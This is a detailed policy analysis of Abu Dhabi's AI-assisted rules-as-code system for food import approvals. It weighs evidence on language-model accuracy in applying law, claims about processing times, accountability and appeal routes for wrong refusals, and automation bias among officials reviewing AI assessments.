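Abu Dhabi does not appear to have published an error rate for MRG, so the best evidence comes from tests of similar systems elsewhere. In those tests, language models applied clear rules to clear facts fairly well, but they were much less reliable when they had to write the rules or when a rule had several layers of exceptions. Most of the tests used models from 2025 and early 2026. Newer models would probably score higher, but MRG may use GPT-5.2, which is about as old as the models tested.

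### Writing the rules

*AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), by Georgetown University's Beeck Center and the Massive Data Institute, describes four early experiments on food assistance (SNAP) and public health insurance (Medicaid) in seven US states. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and the model GPT-4o about eligibility, then asked GPT-4o the same questions with the policy documents supplied. They also had models write eligibility rules from a template and produce software code.

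The chatbots gave mixed answers and often stated wrong information confidently, according to Digital Government Hub's summary of *AI-Powered Rules as Code*. They converted policies into code better when the prompts were detailed and the policy's logic was simple. The tests included GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

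A newer and harder test used Dutch environmental law. A government website tells people whether they need a permit by running their answers through decision models, which work like flowcharts. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* compared the official flowcharts with ones that GPT-5.1 wrote from the same legal text. GPT-5.1 also received the questions and possible results, so it only had to write the logic connecting them. Across 58 flowcharts and 13,080 combinations of answers, its versions gave the same result as the official ones 51–53% of the time on average.

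That level of agreement would be useless in a permit office, but the average slightly understates the model's ability. The test counted rare combinations of answers as much as common ones, and it ran the model with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Of the 24 flowcharts that determine which rules apply to an activity, 17 contained a placeholder that was always false, so they had little real logic to recover. Excluding those 17 raised agreement for this type of flowchart from about 43% to 57%.

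GPT-5.1 also had five attempts at each flowchart, with a different worked example each time. Its best attempt matched the official version completely for 19 of the 58 flowcharts, and in at least 90% of cases for 29. The model could often succeed, but not reliably, so a team using it would need test cases with known answers to identify the best attempt.

Reading an AI-generated flowchart isn't enough to tell whether it applies a rule correctly. For a rule on wind turbine noise, GPT-5.1 produced a flowchart that looked much like the official one but agreed with it in only 30% of cases. For alarm systems, its flowchart used two decision steps instead of nine and agreed every time, because most of the official steps had no effect on the outcome. Long sentences were associated with flowcharts that looked less like the official ones, as were cross-references in some of the flowcharts, but the wind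 turbine and alarm examples show that resemblance is a poor measure of accuracy.

### Applying the rules to cases

*Code-as-Auditor* tested whether a model could identify violations in 406 decisions by South Korea's privacy regulator. When asked directly, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, found 87.5% of the violations, but the paper's scores imply that only about 18% of the violations it reported were real. With code that GPT-5 had written from the law, the same model found 80% of the violations, and about 42% of those it reported were real.

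Qwen2.5-7B is far weaker than anything OpenAI would supply to a government, so MRG should do better. But GPT-5 had already condensed each Korean decision into a short description, so Qwen never had to find a date in a badly scanned certificate, which MRG presumably does routinely.

AI models can also misapply exceptions. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave models the full text of rules in which one exception cancels another. For example, a food import rule might exempt samples from needing a certificate unless they contain meat. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, got 61 of 68 cases right on an invented law about certifying spacecraft. The researchers reran the seven failures ten times each, and the model was wrong every time, so taking the majority answer from repeated runs would not have helped.

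In all seven cases the model rejected someone who qualified. A prompt aimed at this problem reduced the wrong rejections to four but added 20 wrong approvals. By April most of the original failures had disappeared, although the model's name was the same and no new version had been announced. A system's accuracy can therefore change without its owner doing anything.

The three authors work for Aethis, a company developing a rival system that runs fixed code, so they have a reason to emphasise these failures. Their system got all 225 scenarios in the study right, but this mostly means the program followed its own specification.

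The closest parallel to MRG is a test on loans. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a system that checked 11 applications against 36 rules (396 checks). The applications contained 13 known exceptions to policy, and the system marked 11 correctly. It identified one of the other two but marked the rule as compliant because the application already mentioned the problem. In the other, it failed to detect that the loan's covenants (conditions the borrower must keep to) were missing.

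The system also found problems that people had overlooked, such as missing collateral, and it raised some false alarms. This is encouraging, but 13 exceptions is a very small sample. A system that gets 11 out of 13 right could have a true success rate from about 55% to 98%.

### Which mistakes does a cited clause expose?

A cited clause helps more with some mistakes than with others. The invented chilled lamb case, with its 30-day limit for certificates, can illustrate four kinds of mistake.

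| Source of error | Example | Does the cited clause expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated rule | The code allows 60 days | Yes, if the official reads the clause, which says 30 |
| Misread fact | The system reads 01/09/2026 (1 September) as 9 January | No, the official has to open the certificate |
| Missing exception or amendment | The system ignores the 45 days for sea freight in Article 19 | No, the exception is in another article |
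| Term that needs judgement | The system passes a label as "adequate" | Partly, the official sees the vague word but still has to look at the label |

A language model can also cite the right provision and misapply it. In one of the Korean cases, an agency passed facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but did not publish the details of the outsourcing until October 2021. The law required that people be able to look up those details at any time. A model correctly cited Article 26(2) but concluded that the agency had complied because it had published the details. An official who checked only that Article 26(2) exists and concerns outsourcing would have missed the error.

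In another case, GPT-5's analysis covered a data breach but omitted a separate ban on processing resident registration numbers. Citations could not have revealed the omission, because the ban was never part of the analysis. MRG would be easier to check if it listed every condition it tested, including those the application passed, because an experienced officer might then notice a missing one.

The same list could show which facts the system failed to find. *Code-as-Auditor* sensibly records a missing fact as "None" rather than as a yes or a no, but acknowledges that this doesn't show whether the file lacks the fact or the model failed to extract it.

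### How do small errors accumulate?

An application usually has to meet many conditions. If there are 20, and the system checks each independently with 98% accuracy, the chance that all 20 checks are right is:

```
0.98 ^ 20 = 0.67
```

About a third of applications would therefore contain at least one wrong check. With 36 conditions, as in the loan test, 48% would be free of errors. The system would need to be about 99.95% accurate on each condition to get all 20 right in 99% of applications.

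In practice, errors are rarely independent. One blurred scan can cause errors in five checks, which concentrates the errors in fewer applications. At 98% accuracy per check, the share of applications with no errors could be anywhere from 60%, if no application has more than one error, to 98%, if all the checks go wrong on the same applications.

A system like this would also raise false objections to many valid import applications but let few bad shipments through. Suppose an application must meet all 20 conditions to be approved. If it does, any error produces a false objection, so about 33% of valid applications would get one. If it breaks exactly one condition, the system passes it only by missing that failure and getting the other 19 checks right. The chance of that is 0.02 × 0.98^19, or about 1.4%. This trade-off may be tolerable if officials can clear the false objections quickly.

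GDP.pdf provides some evidence that errors accumulate. In this test, models answer professional questions about long documents with tables, charts and footnotes, and they get credit for a task only if they meet every criterion. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%. Each task has about 13 criteria, so if they were independent, a model that met each one about 92% of the time would get roughly that score. The documents are probably harder than most import files, but small error rates would compound in the same way in those files.

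### GPT-6.2 Astra guesses on 59% of what it doesn't know

OpenAI's newer flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a worrying "hallucination rate" of 59% on another test at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This means that, of the questions it failed to answer correctly, the model guessed on 59% instead of admitting that it didn't know. The rate excludes questions it answered correctly, so if it got 600 of 1,000 right, it would guess wrongly on 236 of the others and decline to answer 164.

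The test asks 3,000 factual questions on many topics, which the model has to answer without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. MRG is closer to an open-book exam, because the system has the regulation and the application and needs to apply one to the other. The 59% is therefore not an estimate of MRG's error rate.

A model that tends to guess could still make errors when information is missing. If the date on a certificate is smudged, the system should report that it can't read the date, but such a model may supply a plausible one. It might also fill a gap in the rules from memory. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (2026) examines whether models that recall US benefit limits from memory give one state's figure for another. The equivalent in the UAE would be applying Dubai's limit to a shipment into Abu Dhabi. Giving the model the text of the rules makes this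 less likely, if somebody keeps the text up to date.

### Arabic and English versions of a rule

Arabic is the UAE's official language, and the Arabic text of a law normally prevails over a translation. But many importers and their documents use English. It is unclear whether the MRG team converts the Arabic text or an English translation into rules, or whether it compares the two.

Translating a law can remove an ambiguity in the original. The Arabic word *shahn* can mean loading or shipping. If a translator writes "loading" and a programmer works from the English, the code will count the 30 days to the loading date, although the Arabic might have meant the sailing date. Checking the code against the cited English clause would not reveal the ambiguity, because the two would match.

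There is less evidence on how well models handle legal text in Arabic than in English. Existing tests include ArabLegalEval, which *AraLingBench* (2025) lists in a review of Arabic benchmarks, and *ALARB* (2025), which covers legal argument. A high score on either would be reassuring but wouldn't show that a model reads the Arabic and English versions of the same import rule the same way. DGE could test this directly by running the same applications against both versions and having a bilingual lawyer examine every difference in the results.

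### Which figures would show that the pilot works?

The Datatech Times' *OpenAI and Abu Dhabi launch machine-readable government platform* (2026) describes the compliance system as already deployed, so DGE should be able to collect error figures from real cases. A single accuracy figure would not be enough. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 applications deserve approval and 50 deserve refusal. A system that recommended approving everything would be 95% accurate and would miss all 50 bad ones. More useful figures would be:

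- **Wrong approvals:** the share of applications deserving refusal that the system passed.
- **Wrong refusals:** the share of sound applications that it failed.
- **Overrides:** how often officials rejected its assessment, and how often they were right to.
- **Referrals:** the share of applications that it left to people as too complex.

Wrong approvals matter most for safety, since they could put bad meat in shops. Wrong refusals cost importers money, especially when the goods spoil. Referrals matter because a system can get a very low error rate by deciding only the easiest cases and referring the rest.

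A low override rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the system is accurate or that officials have got used to accepting its recommendations. DGE could find out which by having other officials decide a random sample of the same applications without seeing the AI's assessment. It would also need ADAFSA's error rate from before the pilot, because wrongly approving 2% of bad applications would be an improvement if people used to wrongly approve 4%.

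Comparing the system with past decisions is cheaper but can mislead. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a test of policy questions in which two records have the same question, person and policy but different answers in the key. To be marked right, the model must ask whether the person is Native American in one and simply answer "No" in the other. The answers differ because of a fact the model never receives, so no model could reliably get both right. ADAFSA's old files may have the same problem if an officer refused a shipment after a phone call that nobody wrote down.

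The sample also has to be large. If reviewers checked 300 randomly chosen approvals and found no mistakes, up to about 1% of all approvals could still be wrong. A pilot that approved ten applications a day would take a month to produce those 300.

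## Will processing times fall from days to minutes?

Processing times could fall from days to minutes for routine cases, but DGE does not appear to have published any measured times for MRG. Much of an applicant's wait also comes from steps other than checking rules. For example, importers have to get certificates, and some goods need an inspection.

### Where the claim comes from

On 3 November CairoScene reported that routine approvals that once took days of manual review "could be processed within minutes and around the clock". This is a forecast for routine approvals only, and CairoScene didn't quote an official or give a measured processing time.

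Three days later, The National published Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026), whose headline ended "from days to minutes". The headline leaves out "routine" and "could", so it seems to mean that all decisions will be faster. The line below it cites an unnamed "senior Abu Dhabi official" for the start of the partnership but not for the time savings.

Al Dhawyani seems to be the first named official to make the claim. In his December talk, he said the faster import clearance had already been achieved. What had been a forecast about routine approvals about a month earlier was now presented as a result for one service, with no published figures to support it.

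The National isn't a neutral source on Abu Dhabi's claims. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's vice-president and a brother of its president, controls the company that owns the newspaper, International Media Investments. The day after the signing, its editorial *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026) praised the emirate for showing how technology and reliable government can "reinforce one another". The claim about speed could still be true, but it would be more convincing from an auditor or from importers.

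### What is an applicant waiting for?

Processing time normally runs from a complete application to a decision. An applicant's whole wait is longer:

| Stage | What takes the time | Can MRG shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Completing documents | Getting certificates from suppliers, vets and foreign authorities | Only by showing sooner that something is missing |
| Queueing | The file waits for a free officer | Yes, if officers need less time for each file |
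| Rule check | Someone compares the facts with the rules | Yes, directly |
| Official's decision | An officer reads the assessment and decides | Partly |
| Inspection or payment | Officers examine or sample goods, and the applicant pays fees | No |

Waiting in the queue may well be the longest stage. Suppose an office receives 100 applications a day and an officer needs 30 minutes for each. Seven officers working seven hours each can decide 98, so the office falls two behind every day. After 100 working days, 200 applications are waiting. A new application then waits about two days for an officer, although the work still takes half an hour.

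If MRG cut the officer's work to five minutes, two officers could decide 168 applications a day and the queue would disappear. One officer could decide only 84, so the office would fall 16 further behind every day, which is worse than before. The wait depends on how many officers ADAFSA keeps as well as on how fast the AI is.

MRG can't make a foreign vet issue a certificate sooner, but it could save an importer who forgets one a lot of time. Suppose each review used to take three days. An importer who left out the halal certificate would wait three days to learn of the mistake, spend three days getting the certificate and wait three more for approval, for a total of nine days. With ten-minute reviews, the same importer would wait three days and 20 minutes, nearly all of it spent getting the certificate.

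ADAFSA has also sped up some imports by other means. With Abu Dhabi Customs, it created a "Golden List" of foods with a strong compliance record. These foods go through simplified procedures, which lets inspectors concentrate on high-risk products, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In collaboration with Abu Dhabi Customs Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety*. If a product on the list now clears in minutes, the list may account for as much of the speedup as MRG does.

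One permit is a small part of the wait for a company that wants to open a shop or factory. Ahmed Jasim Al Zaabi, who chairs the Abu Dhabi Department of Economic Development, made this point in September when he said that speed covers everything from the decision to invest to the start of operations, according to Middle East Events' *Abu Dhabi Moves To Shorten The Time From Investment Decision To Operation* (2026). That includes premises, utility connections and banking.

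In 2021, more than 20 government bodies reduced the requirements for starting a commercial activity by 71%, partly by removing duplicates. Faster checks shorten the applicant's wait, but dropping a requirement eliminates both the wait for that check and the work of meeting the requirement.

Officials promise much smaller reductions when they count more of these steps. Emirates 24|7's *Streamlined regulatory processes target 53% reduction in time to open a business* (2026) says the 53% target applies to five sectors. Going from three days to ten minutes would be a 99.8% reduction.

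### A worked example with 100 applications

A single average can hide who benefits. Suppose that 100 applications each used to take 72 hours. With MRG, 80 routine ones take 10 minutes (one-sixth of an hour), and 20 complex ones still take 72 hours. The mean is:

```
(80 × 1/6 + 20 × 72) / 100 = 14.5 hours
```

The median processing time is 10 minutes, so DGE could truthfully announce that as the time for a typical application, although 20 of the 100 applications are no faster than before. Those 20 account for 99% of the remaining waiting time.

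The result is sensitive to how many cases are routine and to what happens to the others:

| Invented case | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 take 72 hours (before MRG) | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| 80 take 10 minutes, 20 take 72 hours | 10 minutes | 14.5 hours |
| 40 take 10 minutes, 60 take 72 hours | 72 hours | 43.3 hours |
| 80 take 10 minutes, 20 take 36 hours | 10 minutes | 7.3 hours |

If only 40 cases are routine, the median doesn't change, even though 40 applicants get an answer almost immediately. If most cases are routine and officers use the time they save to decide complex cases twice as fast, the mean halves but the median stays at 10 minutes. Faster decisions on complex cases might be the more valuable result, since those applicants wait longest, but a headline based on the median wouldn't reflect them.

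Errors would make the fast group smaller. If each application went through 20 checks that were each 98% accurate, a third of the 80 routine applications could draw a false objection. Sending those back to the 72-hour queue would raise the mean from 14.5 hours to about 34.

### Can an official decide in ten minutes, or at night?

Since officials are supposed to make every final decision, the promised processing time has to include their review. For the hypothetical lamb shipment, checking two dates against one clause might take less than a minute. But if an application has 20 conditions, spending 30 seconds on each takes the full ten minutes, probably without time to open many attachments. If the official spends only one minute on the whole file, that leaves three seconds per condition, and the official is in effect trusting the system.

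It is harder to see how approvals "around the clock" would work. The system may assess applications at night and leave the decisions for officers to make in the morning. An importer who applied at 6 pm on a Friday would then wait 62 hours for a decision, until an officer arrived at 8 am on Monday, even if the assessment was ready by 6:10 pm on Friday. ADAFSA could instead pay officers to work nights and weekends, which might make sense for fresh food. But if approvals go out when no officer is on duty, the system is making the decisions, whoever is formally responsible for them.

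Neighbouring Dubai has openly removed people from some government decisions. Its municipality plans to issue building permits for private and investment villas "without human intervention" and keep manual review for exceptional cases, according to *Dubai to cut building permit processing times from days to minutes* (Saseendran, 2026). A Dubai Customs cargo system also makes decisions in real time without a person, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mansoor bin Mohammed attends launch of AI powered Advance Cargo Information system*.

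Abu Dhabi wants similar speed with an official involved in every decision, which is harder. The digital strategy's goal of automating every government process is compatible with this safeguard only if "process" means the steps before the decision.

Staff cuts could weaken the safeguard even if the policy stayed the same. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. There is no sign of such cuts at ADAFSA, but if it used MRG to reduce its staff, the remaining officers would have less time to question each assessment.

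### Measured time savings in other governments

The closest published result comes from the UAE's federal government. On 30 November, the Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology reported that some industrial transactions now take five minutes instead of five days (Rasheed, 2026, *UAE revolutionises industrial transactions with AI*). Preparing a customs exemption application takes one minute instead of 15.

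These figures suggest that "days to minutes" is possible for some transactions, but they don't show how much of the gain came from AI. The ministry also linked 15 services and removed 275 data fields that investors used to fill in, and a shorter form would save time even without AI. The five-minute transactions could also be a small and easy share of the total. The ministry tested the services with 12 of the country's largest factories, which probably have staff who deal with permits regularly, so a small company might have more trouble.

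The ministry also reported saving 14,600 staff hours a year. That is exactly 40 hours a day for 365 days, so it looks more like an estimate than a total from time records. At about 1,800 working hours per person a year, it equals the work of roughly eight full-time employees, which is useful but modest compared with the headline claim that processing fell from five days to five minutes.

Dubai's building permit system has not had time to produce comparable results. The municipality announced it in August 2026 with a 26-week schedule covering development, a pilot with engineering firms and then full use. If work started at once, it would finish in February 2027. The municipality also plans for the system to check a design before the applicant submits it. This could save more time than a fast decision, because an architect could correct a mistake without being refused and having to apply again.

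OpenAI has given a less dramatic example from Minnesota, where state linguists use ChatGPT to draft translations and then review the drafts. Work that once took weeks now takes under 48 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access to AI* (2026), which repeats the company's announcement. The article doesn't give the number of documents or explain how the time was measured. As with MRG, a person checks the AI's work, and in Minnesota the time fell from weeks to days. For California, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* says only that its tools "could mean faster processing of government applications".

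OpenAI and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory got a more disappointing result when they tested how well AI agents could help write American environmental reviews, the long studies that federal law requires before many large projects. gentic.news' *AI Meets Infrastructure* reports that the agents could reduce drafting time by about 15%. Its headline mistakenly applies this figure to "Federal Permitting Time", but drafting is only one part of the process. If drafting took half of a two-year review, the saving would be about eight weeks.

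Blockchain News' *OpenAI PNNL partnership federal permitting AI benchmark* reports that the partners still expect average approval times to fall from months to weeks eventually. They have not set a date, and a 15% saving on drafting would fall far short of that reduction. The report also warns that the models may not flag incomplete or inconsistent source material unless instructed to. A system with this weakness could assess a food import file quickly but leave an officer to discover that a certificate is missing.

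Trials of general office assistants have also had mixed results. In late 2024 Britain's Government Digital Service gave about 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Abu Dhabi also uses. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). But people are not very good at estimating how much time they have saved. Britain's Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot and found no robust evidence that time savings had improved productivity. Copilot users there wrote emails slightly faster than colleagues without it, but analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately.

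Even if AI saves each officer only 26 minutes a day, waiting times could drop sharply in an office that is slightly short of staff. The seven officers in the queueing example would gain three hours a day between them, enough for six more applications. The office, which was falling two applications behind every day, would instead catch up by four a day and clear its backlog of 200 in 50 working days.

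### What data would confirm the claim?

ADAFSA could probably answer the question from records it already keeps. For each application in the pilot, it would need to know when the applicant first submitted it, when it was complete, when the AI assessed it, when an official decided on it and when the goods were released. It could then compare these times with those from the same months a year earlier, separately for each type of product. If MRG expands to construction permits or business licences, each service would need its own comparison, because fast freelance licences could lower a combined average even if building permits were still slow.

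The median and mean processing times would be a good start. The time within which 90% of applicants get a decision would also help, because it shows how long complex cases take. In the first worked example, it stays at 72 hours.

The figures need to include refused and returned applications. Otherwise DGE could report only approvals, which may be the simplest cases. A returned application should also count as one case from its first submission to its final decision. Otherwise the application from the importer who forgot the halal certificate would count as two cases, each processed in ten minutes, even though the importer waited three days.

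A before-and-after comparison would still mix MRG's effect with those of the Golden List, seasonal trade and changes in staffing. ADAFSA could avoid much of this by sending half of new applications, chosen at random, through MRG for a month and the rest through ordinary review. If the same officers handled both groups, time saved on the MRG applications would let them decide the ordinary ones faster too, so the comparison would understate the benefit. Separate, equally experienced teams would solve that.

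ADAFSA could also record how long officers spend on each assessment and when they approve it. If most approvals came within seconds of the assessment, or from accounts whose owners were off duty, officials would not really be making the final decisions.

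## Who is responsible for a wrong decision, and how can it be contested?

If ADAFSA wrongly refuses a shipment after an MRG check, it is almost certainly responsible for the decision. The importer can complain to ADAFSA and then sue. But DGE has not announced whether the importer would find out that AI was involved, and fresh food would spoil long before a court case ended.

### Who answers for a mistake?

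Abu Dhabi has announced three safeguards. Officials keep oversight and accountability for final decisions, each assessment can be traced to a rule, and people handle complex cases. The official statement in Gulf News assigns accountability to "government officials" without naming a post or a public body.

Several people could contribute to one mistake. In the invented example of lamb shipped by sea, the limit for certificates was 45 days rather than 30. The team that translated the rules may have left out this exception, and the officer may have signed the refusal without noticing. Because the officer made the final decision, they could be blamed for another office's omission.

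*Administrative & Public Law* (Anis, 2025), a guide from the UAE law firm Hadef & Partners, explains that people complain to the public body that issued a decision, and that a court can order the responsible body to pay compensation. The importer therefore doesn't have to work out who did what. Whether ADAFSA could then recover the compensation from OpenAI or Inception42 depends on unpublished contracts.

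DGE's chairman described a more demanding standard in *How AI can deliver a new era of government access and trust* (Al Kuttab, 2026). He wrote that public institutions must remain clearly responsible wherever "rights, health, liberty or material outcomes are involved". He added that government must be able to ask why a system made a recommendation, what data shaped it and how someone can challenge or correct the result. These are principles in an essay, so an importer probably couldn't rely on them in court.

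The UAE does not appear to have a general law on how officials may use AI to decide applications. Its federal data protection law gives people a right to object to some automated decisions, but it exempts government bodies. Even if it applied to them, MRG might not count as automated decision-making, since an official approves each result.

### Will applicants know that AI was used?

DGE hasn't announced whether it will tell applicants about the AI check or show them the assessment. It also hasn't offered them a fresh review by an officer who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

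Traceability would help an importer much more if the refusal letter included the assessment. If the letter gave the reason as "certificate 34 days old, limit 30, Article 12(3)" instead of just "documents not compliant", the importer would know what to contest and could write back the same afternoon to say the goods came by sea.

When someone reports a broken streetlight through TAMM, the department can't close the request until that person confirms the repair, according to Stanciuc. DGE could similarly let importers dispute one line of an assessment before a refusal becomes final.

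Otherwise, an importer may have to sue to see the assessment. Anis describes a federal guide under which public bodies answer requests for information within 15 working days, but the guide is meant for federal authorities and exempts trade secrets. If the importer sues, the court will tend to ask the public body for relevant documents.

### How does an applicant challenge a refusal?

The first step is normally a formal complaint, called a grievance, to the body that made the decision. Some laws require one before a lawsuit. The main time limits are in Article 3 of the civil procedure law (UAE Ministry of Justice, *Federal Decree Law No. 42*, 2022). A person has 60 days from learning of a decision to sue for its cancellation. A grievance interrupts that period and gives the public body 60 days to answer. The body must give reasons for a rejection. If it doesn't answer, the law treats the silence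 as a rejection, and a new 60 days to sue begins.

An invented case shows how long this can take:

| Event | Days after the refusal |
|---|---|
| The importer files a grievance | 20 |
| ADAFSA has not replied, which counts as a rejection | 80 |
| Last day to sue | 140 |
| Judgment, if the importer sues on the last day | about 320 to 500 |

The final row uses Anis's estimate that a straightforward case takes six to 12 months. Either way, the lamb would spoil long before the case ended. A quick answer to the grievance is therefore much more useful than the right to sue when the goods are perishable.

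Anis says the 60-day limit applies to federal decisions, although the article itself refers to administrative decisions in general. ADAFSA belongs to the emirate, which has its own courts, so a different limit might apply. An importer would still be wise to treat 60 days as the deadline.

ADAFSA's procedure for appealing penalties, such as a restaurant closure, is more generous. Businesses have 60 days to appeal, and if they get no response within 90 days, their complaint succeeds, according to Arabian Business' *Abu Dhabi to impose seven kinds of penalties against food safety violators*. The article doesn't indicate that this procedure covers refused imports.

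A lawsuit against ADAFSA would probably start in the specialised court for family, civil and administrative matters. Khaleej Times' *Special Abu Dhabi court set up for rental disputes, family matters* (2020) reported the court's creation. According to The Law Reporters' *Abu Dhabi Courts Record 98% Case Completion Rate* (2025), it completed 99% of 10,564 registered cases in the first half of 2025. That total covers every type of case, so it doesn't show how often people sued a government body or won.

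The losing party can appeal to the Court of Appeal and then the Court of Cassation, according to UAE Government's *Three levels of court*. Under amendments announced in December 2025, an appeal must include its grounds from the start or the court will reject it, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government Issues a Federal Decree-Law Amending Certain Provisions* (2025). Claims against a federal ministry go to the federal courts instead, so an importer refused by both ADAFSA and a ministry might need two lawsuits.

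Abu Dhabi probably couldn't exempt MRG decisions from court review. In August 2024 the UAE's top federal court ruled in a medical case that the constitution protects everyone's right to challenge a final administrative decision, according to Mondaq's *Judicial review of health authority decisions*. Abu Dhabi has its own top court, but the same constitution applies there.

### What can a court put right?

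Courts can cancel a decision if the public body misapplied the law or had a defective reason for the decision. Overlooking the sea freight exception would probably fall under the first ground, and misreading the date on a certificate under the second. The importer wouldn't need to prove how the AI made the mistake, only that the refusal was wrong.

Challenging the system itself would be harder. Anis notes that courts don't usually review preliminary acts, and an AI assessment that an official still has to approve seems to be one. Courts also normally review regulations only when someone challenges a decision based on them, and only people the decision directly affects can sue. A trade association that found a mistake in the machine-readable rules might have to wait until ADAFSA refused one of its members. If that member won, the court would cancel that refusal, but it might not order DGE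 to correct the code.

A court can also order a public body to act, pause a decision temporarily or award compensation. Pausing a refusal doesn't give the importer an approval, so an order to act would be more useful. For compensation, the importer has to prove both that the decision was unlawful and that it caused a loss. *No Automatic Right to Compensation in the UAE for Illegal Administrative Decisions*, by the law firm Al Tamimi & Company, illustrates this with an Abu Dhabi case about a finance manager's dismissal.

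### Do officials notice when the AI is wrong?

Human oversight helps only if officials reject bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Dratsch and colleagues found a strong effect among doctors in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, which gave the doctors a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

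| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion they saw was wrong. Comparing two dates takes less judgement than reading an X-ray, so food import officers might do better on simple conditions. Vague conditions, such as whether a label is "adequate", call for judgement more like the radiologists'.

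An experiment with civil servants was more reassuring. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and information that contradicted it. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. But this only compares two kinds of advice, and people can defer too much to both. The experiment also took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits affair, when officials may have been unusually suspicious of algorithms.

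ADAFSA could test its officers by occasionally inserting a mistake into an assessment and recording who notices. Airports do something similar when they add fake images of weapons to baggage scans. ADAFSA would have to correct each planted mistake before a decision went out.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

A faulty government rule can affect many people at once. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion in supposed debts from 2015 to 2019, according to a 2026 Taipei Times article by Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh.

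The scheme's main fault was that it spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, although entitlement depended on income in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights and then lost their job would have earned A$26,000 that year. Averaging made it look as though they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 16 when they had no work and were entitled to benefits. A public inquiry found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The computer applied the rule exactly as written, so better AI wouldn't have fixed the problem.

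In the Netherlands, the tax authorities wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that the authorities' system treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of risk. Parents received demands for tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in 2021.

Individual complaints were a poor way to correct either system. Each family saw only its own case. People also had to prove they didn't owe the money, which was hardest for those with little time, money or legal help.

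### How does a food import check differ?

An importer is asking for permission, whereas the Australian and Dutch governments were demanding money back. Importers are usually companies that know the rules and apply repeatedly, so they are more likely to notice an odd refusal quickly. If the system suddenly began rejecting every sea shipment of lamb, several of them would probably phone ADAFSA that week.

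The scale is also smaller, though not trivial. Khalil (2024) reported 72,959 food shipments through Abu Dhabi's ports in a year, or about 200 a day. If MRG handled all of them and one faulty rule affected 5%, about ten shipments a day would get a wrong result. A public body has 60 days to answer a grievance, and in that time the rule would affect about 600 shipments.

Wrongly refusing food can be impossible to reverse, because the authorities send rejected food to landfill under supervision, as Gulf News' *56 tonnes of food unfit for human consumption destroyed in Abu Dhabi* describes. Much rejected food goes back abroad instead. Khalil's figures include about 2,465 tonnes returned to exporting countries and 159 tonnes rejected at the border.

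Shoppers are most at risk from a wrong approval, but they have no part in the application. The importer has no reason to complain about an approval. Appeals can therefore expose wrong refusals but rarely wrong approvals, which ADAFSA has to find through its own inspections.

### Are licences and construction permits excluded?

CairoScene reported a ban on autonomous decisions in cases affecting rights, eligibility or essential services. The ban is in some tension with the plan to extend MRG to licences and construction permits. Whether the ban should apply depends partly on the outcome of each application.

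| Case | Possible effect | Should the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing an unchanged freelance licence | The holder keeps working | Probably not |
| Refusing a first freelance licence | The applicant can't legally do the work | Yes |
| Refusing an extra storey | The owner can't build on their own land | Probably |
| Approving an unsafe balcony | Residents could get hurt | Yes, as a high-stakes case |

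The two refusals do not seem minor. Anis lists licensing among the decisions that courts can review and notes that the UAE constitution secures a right to work. For foreign residents, permission to work can also affect whether they may stay in the country.

DGE could let the system recommend simple approvals and have an officer examine every likely refusal from the beginning. That would work for most freelance licences but wouldn't be enough for construction, where a wrong approval can be more dangerous than a wrong refusal.

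Under Al Kuttab's wording, even the current pilot looks sensitive, because unsafe food affects health and a lost shipment is a material outcome. That would matter if DGE later let the system approve routine imports on its own. Lootah told Yovchev that each AI deployment involves explicit decisions about where "the human retains full authority". Publishing those decisions for MRG would answer most of these questions.

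### Trust, consent and central authority

Supporters can make a good case that a fixed rule is fairer because it treats identical applications alike, whereas two officers may read "adequate" differently. ADAFSA's director general, Saeed Al Bahri Al Ameri, made a similar argument for the authority's standard penalties, which he expected to ensure "unified treatment". Cited clauses should also make it harder for an officer to refuse someone on a whim.

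An article in The National (2026) praised TAMM for delivering services without people having to apply or submit documents, and called this a redesign of the state's relationship with people. Al Kuttab estimates that handling requests through AI saves people an average of nine trips to service centres a year.

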